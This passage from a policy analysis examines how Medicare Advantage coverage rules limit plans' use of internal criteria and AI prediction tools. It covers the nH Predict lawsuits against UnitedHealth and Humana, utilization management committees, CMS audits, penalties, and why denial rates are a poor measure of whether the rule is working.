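If the plan ends coverage and the patient appeals through the fast-track process, the plan has the burden of proving that termination is correct, either because the care is no longer medically necessary or because another Medicare coverage policy supports ending it. The plan must also give a specific and detailed explanation, including the coverage rules it applied. A printout showing that similar patients went home after 16 days would not meet that standard.

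The rule is harder to apply when a clinician does reassess the patient but knows that the plan expects stays to match the software's prediction. CMS says that the prediction "alone" cannot justify termination, so it could still influence a borderline judgment. An auditor would have to work out from the file whether the clinician formed an independent opinion.

### The AI guardrails that CMS did not adopt

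In November 2024, CMS proposed adding requirements on AI to the regulations for contract year 2026. Plans would have had to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision, and to use any AI in a way that preserved equitable access.

CMS did not finalize these guardrails in April 2025. It acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and said it would consider whether future rulemaking was appropriate. The decision did not change section 422.101(c)(1) or withdraw the 2024 guidance memo.

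CMS's decision to drop the guardrails probably made little practical difference, since they mostly restated existing duties on access and discrimination. The proposed definition of internal coverage criteria, which CMS dropped at the same time, might have mattered more for software, because it covered tools as well as written policies.

CMS's summary of its 2027 proposal does not mention AI in coverage decisions. Early news accounts of the November 2026 package for 2028 focus on other subjects, so anyone relying on the current position should check that proposal's text.

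### The nH Predict lawsuits

The best-known dispute over these tools concerns nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), the program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the human reviewers involved had a strong reason to agree with the software.

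The families of two deceased enrollees sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

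The conduct in the original complaint therefore predates January 1, 2024, when the new coverage provisions began to apply. The plaintiffs amended their complaint in April 2024 and want to represent a wider class, so later denials may become relevant. But Lokken's case is not evidence that the 2023 rule failed, because the rule did not yet apply to him.

The widely repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure does not show how often nH Predict was wrong overall. A reversal rate that high would still be a serious warning about the denials that patients challenged.

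On February 13, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed part of the case (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025), including claims for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one under the implied covenant of good faith, a duty not to deprive the other party of the benefits of a contract. UnitedHealth's lawyer confirmed this in a letter to the judge (Pappas, 2025).

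Much of the argument was about preemption, the principle that federal law displaces conflicting or overlapping state law. The federal standards for MA leave little room for state-law claims about how a plan should make coverage decisions. But the plaintiffs can argue that UnitedHealth broke its own promises. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the allegations rest on plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. A verdict for the plaintiffs would therefore establish that the company broke its contracts, but it might not decide what section 422.101(c)(1) allows software to do.

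The case is still in discovery. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The parties have since argued about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not receive the claims review they had been promised. UnitedHealth sought to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had raised it far too late, but on September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the defense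 and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing experts to October 14. At that point the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar proposed class action in federal court in Louisville, Kentucky. That suit was also filed in 2023, so the denials that prompted it came before the new provisions applied. The court's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued on August 15, granted Humana's motion to dismiss in part and allowed the remaining claims to proceed.

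## How is the rule enforced, and has it changed what plans do?

Since January 1, 2024, an MA organization may use a utilization management policy only if its own utilization management committee has reviewed and approved it (42 CFR 422.137). CMS audits MA organizations and can penalize violations.

### The utilization management committee

A plan's medical director leads the committee. Its members must include practicing physicians from a range of specialties, according to Correa in *CMS Suspends New Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Transparency Rules*, a Georgetown University blog post. At least one must specialize in the care of older people or people with disabilities, and at least one must be independent of the MA organization and free of conflicts of interest. Plans do not have to include enrollees in the committee's work.

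At least once a year, the committee must review all the plan's utilization management policies, including those on prior authorization, to make sure they agree with Medicare's national and local coverage decisions and with current clinical guidelines. The committee does not decide individual cases, so a plan can still apply an approved policy badly to a particular patient.

CMS lets plans adapt an existing committee for this role, such as one that an accrediting organization requires or the pharmacy and therapeutics committee that oversees a plan's drug list. The adapted committee must meet the requirements on membership, scope of work and documentation. A drug committee may therefore need new members before it can review rehabilitation criteria.

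The committee is a fairly weak safeguard by itself, because its leader works for the plan and one independent physician satisfies the conflict-of-interest requirement, regardless of the committee's size. The approval requirement is more useful as a source of evidence for auditors. If a plan cannot show that its committee approved a criterion before staff began using it, an auditor can find a violation without settling any clinical argument.

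### Why a parent company cannot have just one committee

Large insurers often own several MA organizations. CMS allows a committee for each MA organization or for each plan, but not one committee for the whole parent company.

The restriction makes sense because the MA organization holds the contract with CMS and LCDs differ by region. Suppose a parent company owns MA organizations in Florida and Oregon, where the LCDs for the same wound treatment differ. A policy that fits the Florida LCD might add a condition that is not in the Oregon LCD. The Oregon organization's committee has to compare the policy with the Oregon LCD.

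The same people may still sit on both committees. CMS sets no minimum or maximum size, and it suggests that a parent company could use the same core members on every committee and add others depending on the policy under review or the area served. The same physicians could therefore approve a policy for Florida and Oregon on the same day, as long as each committee meets the requirements separately. This makes the ban on a parent-level committee less strict than it appears, though each MA organization remains answerable for its own approvals.

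### The health equity requirements that CMS added and removed

In April 2024, CMS expanded the committee's duties in its rule for contract year 2025. Each committee had to include a member with expertise in health equity and publish an annual analysis of prior authorization. The analysis had to compare approvals and denials for enrollees with disabilities, those receiving the low-income drug subsidy, and those also eligible for Medicaid, but it did not cover racial disparities.

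Correa explains that CMS made the April 2024 amendment in response to data on people eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid. They had up to twice as many denials as other enrollees, despite making fewer prior authorization requests on average. The data came before the amendment, so they are too early to measure the 2023 rule's effects.

CMS proposed in November 2024 that plans report these results for each item or service. It dropped the proposal in April 2025, citing Executive Order 14192, according to the law firm Sidley's *CMS Reverses Course on Certain Medicare Advantage and Part D Proposals* (2025). Correa describes the itemized breakdown as part of the 2024 rule. Sidley describes the existing requirement as covering only aggregate figures, which is more likely to be right because Correa also lists service-level reporting among the proposals that CMS had declined to finalize.

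On June 16, 2025, CMS indicated that it would not enforce the equity requirements. In November 2025, it proposed repealing the equity analysis, according to ASTRO's *CY 2027 Proposed Rule Rescinds Utilization Management Analysis* (2025). *Summary of CMS's Contract Year 2027 Proposed Rule for Medicare Programs* (2025), from the actuarial consulting firm Wakely, identifies the affected paragraphs as section 422.137(c)(5), (d)(6) and (d)(7), which still appear in older copies of the regulation.

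The final rule announced on April 2, 2026 removed the expert member, the analysis and the duty to post it. CMS listed them among the "duplicative and burdensome" requirements it was dropping under the same executive order. GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives June 1, 2026 as the rule's effective date. Most of the rule's provisions apply to coverage from January 1, 2027, according to *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The gap matters little for the equity requirements, since CMS had already stopped enforcing them.

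I find "burdensome" easier to accept than "duplicative." The prior authorization figures that MA organizations must publish from 2026 do not separate enrollees by income, disability or Medicaid eligibility, so they do not replace the lost analysis. But that analysis could not have shown whether any denial broke Medicare's coverage rules. People with disabilities may request different services than other enrollees do, which could partly explain a higher denial rate. The analysis would have helped enforce the 2023 rule mainly by showing auditors where to look.

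The repeal did not change the committee's basic job, and a plan's policies still need its approval. *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* lists no further change to the committee in the November 2026 proposal for 2028.

### The 2024 audits

CMS planned an unusually broad round of audits for the rule's first year. Routine program audits would cover all the usual program areas, with extra attention to the new requirements. For organizations with no routine audit scheduled, CMS added focused audits that covered only how they handle coverage decisions, appeals and grievances, and how well their compliance programs work.

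CMS expected the two kinds of audit together to evaluate plans serving about 88% of people in Medicare Advantage. All of an audited insurer's members count toward that figure even if auditors examine only a small sample of its files, so it doesn't measure the share of denials reviewed.

Physicians working for CMS were to review denied requests and judge whether the plan had followed Medicare's laws, NCDs and LCDs. If a plan had used an internal criterion, they would check whether Medicare's own criteria were incomplete. The auditors were also to check that:

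- the plan had made its internal criteria public and met the other requirements for them
- a physician or other professional with appropriate expertise had issued each adverse medical necessity decision
- the committee had the right members and was carrying out its responsibilities

Reading the case files is the strongest part of this design, because a plan can publish good criteria and then ignore them. In one of the Inspector General's cases, a plan refused to cover a walker because of a limit that was not in the LCD. A reviewer could find that only by comparing the denial with the LCD.

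A review of denied requests will still miss some of the behavior the rule is meant to change. It cannot find requests that doctors never made because the plan had refused so many similar ones. It could also miss refusals that a plan records as "payment" reviews, a relabeling CMS objected to in the 2024 guidance memo, unless the auditors ask for those files too.

### The penalties available

CMS divides its responses to violations into compliance actions and enforcement actions. Compliance actions are notices of noncompliance, warning letters and corrective action plans, which require the organization to fix the problem. Enforcement actions are civil money penalties and sanctions on enrollment or marketing.

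CMS pays plans by the member, so a halt to new enrollment could easily cost a company more than a fine. It is probably the most serious penalty on the list, but CMS has reason to use it sparingly because it limits the choices of people who want to join the plan. None of these penalties directly gives a patient the care that the plan refused, so the patient or the doctor has to appeal to get it.

A penalty against an MA organization shows that CMS punished a breach of the rule's coverage provisions only if the penalty cites one of them, such as section 422.101(b) or (c) or section 422.137. Routine audits cover many other subjects, so a fine in 2024 or 2025 might concern drug coverage or slow handling of complaints.

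### What followed from the audits

The audits seem to have exposed a gap in the 2023 rule, which did not define "internal coverage criteria" and left auditors to work without a definition, as they still do. CMS proposed one in November 2024 in response to information from recent audits, according to RISE Health's *10 things to know about CMS proposed changes to Medicare Advantage* (2024). The proposal does not show how many plans took advantage of the gap or how many denials the auditors considered improper.

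CMS also tried to develop a more systematic test of the criteria themselves. On December 23, 2024, it asked for comments on a plan to collect plans' internal criteria annually and an audit protocol to compare them with sections 422.101 and 422.137. Under CMS's *Audit Protocol and Data Request*, auditors would sample services, look for the plan's criteria on its website, and then ask for evidence that the committee had approved those criteria before the plan used them.

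CMS (2025) told plans in a memo that it had not finalized some of the proposed tools. The draft protocol therefore shows how CMS thought it could test compliance, but it may not match what CMS auditors do now.

The annual collection went ahead, with the first submissions due on April 30, 2026, and later ones due each February 28, according to CMS's *Part C Utilization Management (UM) Annual Data Submission*. The submissions cover the criteria that an organization or its contractors use to process prior authorizations, so a criterion that a plan applies only when it reviews a claim after treatment might not be collected, although section 422.101(b) restricts it just as much.

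### Why denial rates are a poor test

It is harder to establish whether plans now refuse less care that Traditional Medicare would cover than whether they have committees and websites. The rule's intended effect is small compared with the overall denial rate, so it is hard to detect with the most obvious approach, which is to compare denial rates before and after January 2024.

By the Inspector General's estimate, plans improperly denied only about 7 of every 1,000 prior authorization requests before the rule. Eliminating all of these denials, with nothing else changing, would reduce the denial rate from 5% to about 4.35%. Given the estimate's confidence interval, the drop could be from about 0.4 to 1 percentage point. The rule targets only some of these denials, because others came from demands for unnecessary documents and not from a plan's own criteria.

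Ordinary changes in prior authorization can move the denial rate by more than that. A plan that receives 1,000 requests and denies 50 has a denial rate of 5%. If it stops requiring prior authorization for 300 requests of a kind it always approved, it denies 50 out of 700, or 7.1%. The plan looks stricter, even though no patient has lost care and some no longer have to wait for permission. A plan could also lower its rate, just as misleadingly, by adding prior authorization for services it almost always approves.

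Appeals data are also hard to interpret. A hospital that knows the plan must follow the two-midnight benchmark may challenge denials it would once have accepted, which raises the appeal rate and, if it wins, the number of reversals. Those reversals would mean the rule had helped patients on appeal, but also that the plan had not applied it correctly the first time. A plan may also reverse a denial only because the doctor sent a missing document.

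The KFF data that commenters cited against the rule can show whether denials and appeals became more common, but not whether a denial was based on an unauthorized criterion or a national coverage determination.

From 2026, MA organizations must also publish a list of the items and services that need prior authorization, along with eight measures of approvals, denials and decision times. Correa notes that these measures are totals for all items and services under a contract, and that one contract can include hundreds of plans. An insurer could approve nursing facility care much more often and scans less often without its totals visibly changing.

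The rule's effects are also hard to separate from those of other changes. Some MA organizations have joined a voluntary pledge to streamline prior authorization, and if their requests or denials fall afterward, the pledge could be the cause. CMS also acknowledged in 2023 that it did not know how many organizations already followed the new requirements, so even an accurate measure of compliance today would lack a proper baseline.

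### What hospitals report, and what would be better evidence

Hospitals deal with these decisions every day, so their complaints can reveal practices that totals don't show. The American Hospital Association (AHA) welcomed stronger limits on insurers' criteria that are "more restrictive than Traditional Medicare" in its response to CMS's November 2024 proposals. Hospitals evidently still saw such criteria as a problem nearly a year after the provisions took effect. But hospitals earn more when a plan pays for an inpatient stay, and the AHA's statement includes no denial counts or year-to-year comparisons.

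The complaints about "payment" reviews in CMS's guidance memo are weaker evidence of noncompliance. CMS sent the memo on February 6, 2024, five weeks after the provisions began to apply, so most of the complaints probably concerned decisions made before the provisions applied.

Better data would link each denial to the plan's reason for it. In November 2024, CMS described efforts to collect detailed information on initial decisions and appeals, including the plan's rationale for particular items, services or diagnosis codes. An analyst could use that information to find denials that relied on internal criteria and check whether Medicare already had complete criteria for the same service, but would still depend on plans to report their reasons honestly.

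The most direct test is to repeat the Inspector General's case review on denials issued since January 2024 and compare the result with the 13% from 2019. Physician reviewers did similar work in CMS's 2024 audits, but the audit findings would give a comparable percentage only if the auditors had also chosen their cases at random. A new review would also need a larger sample than the first to estimate how many improper denials came from plans' own criteria.
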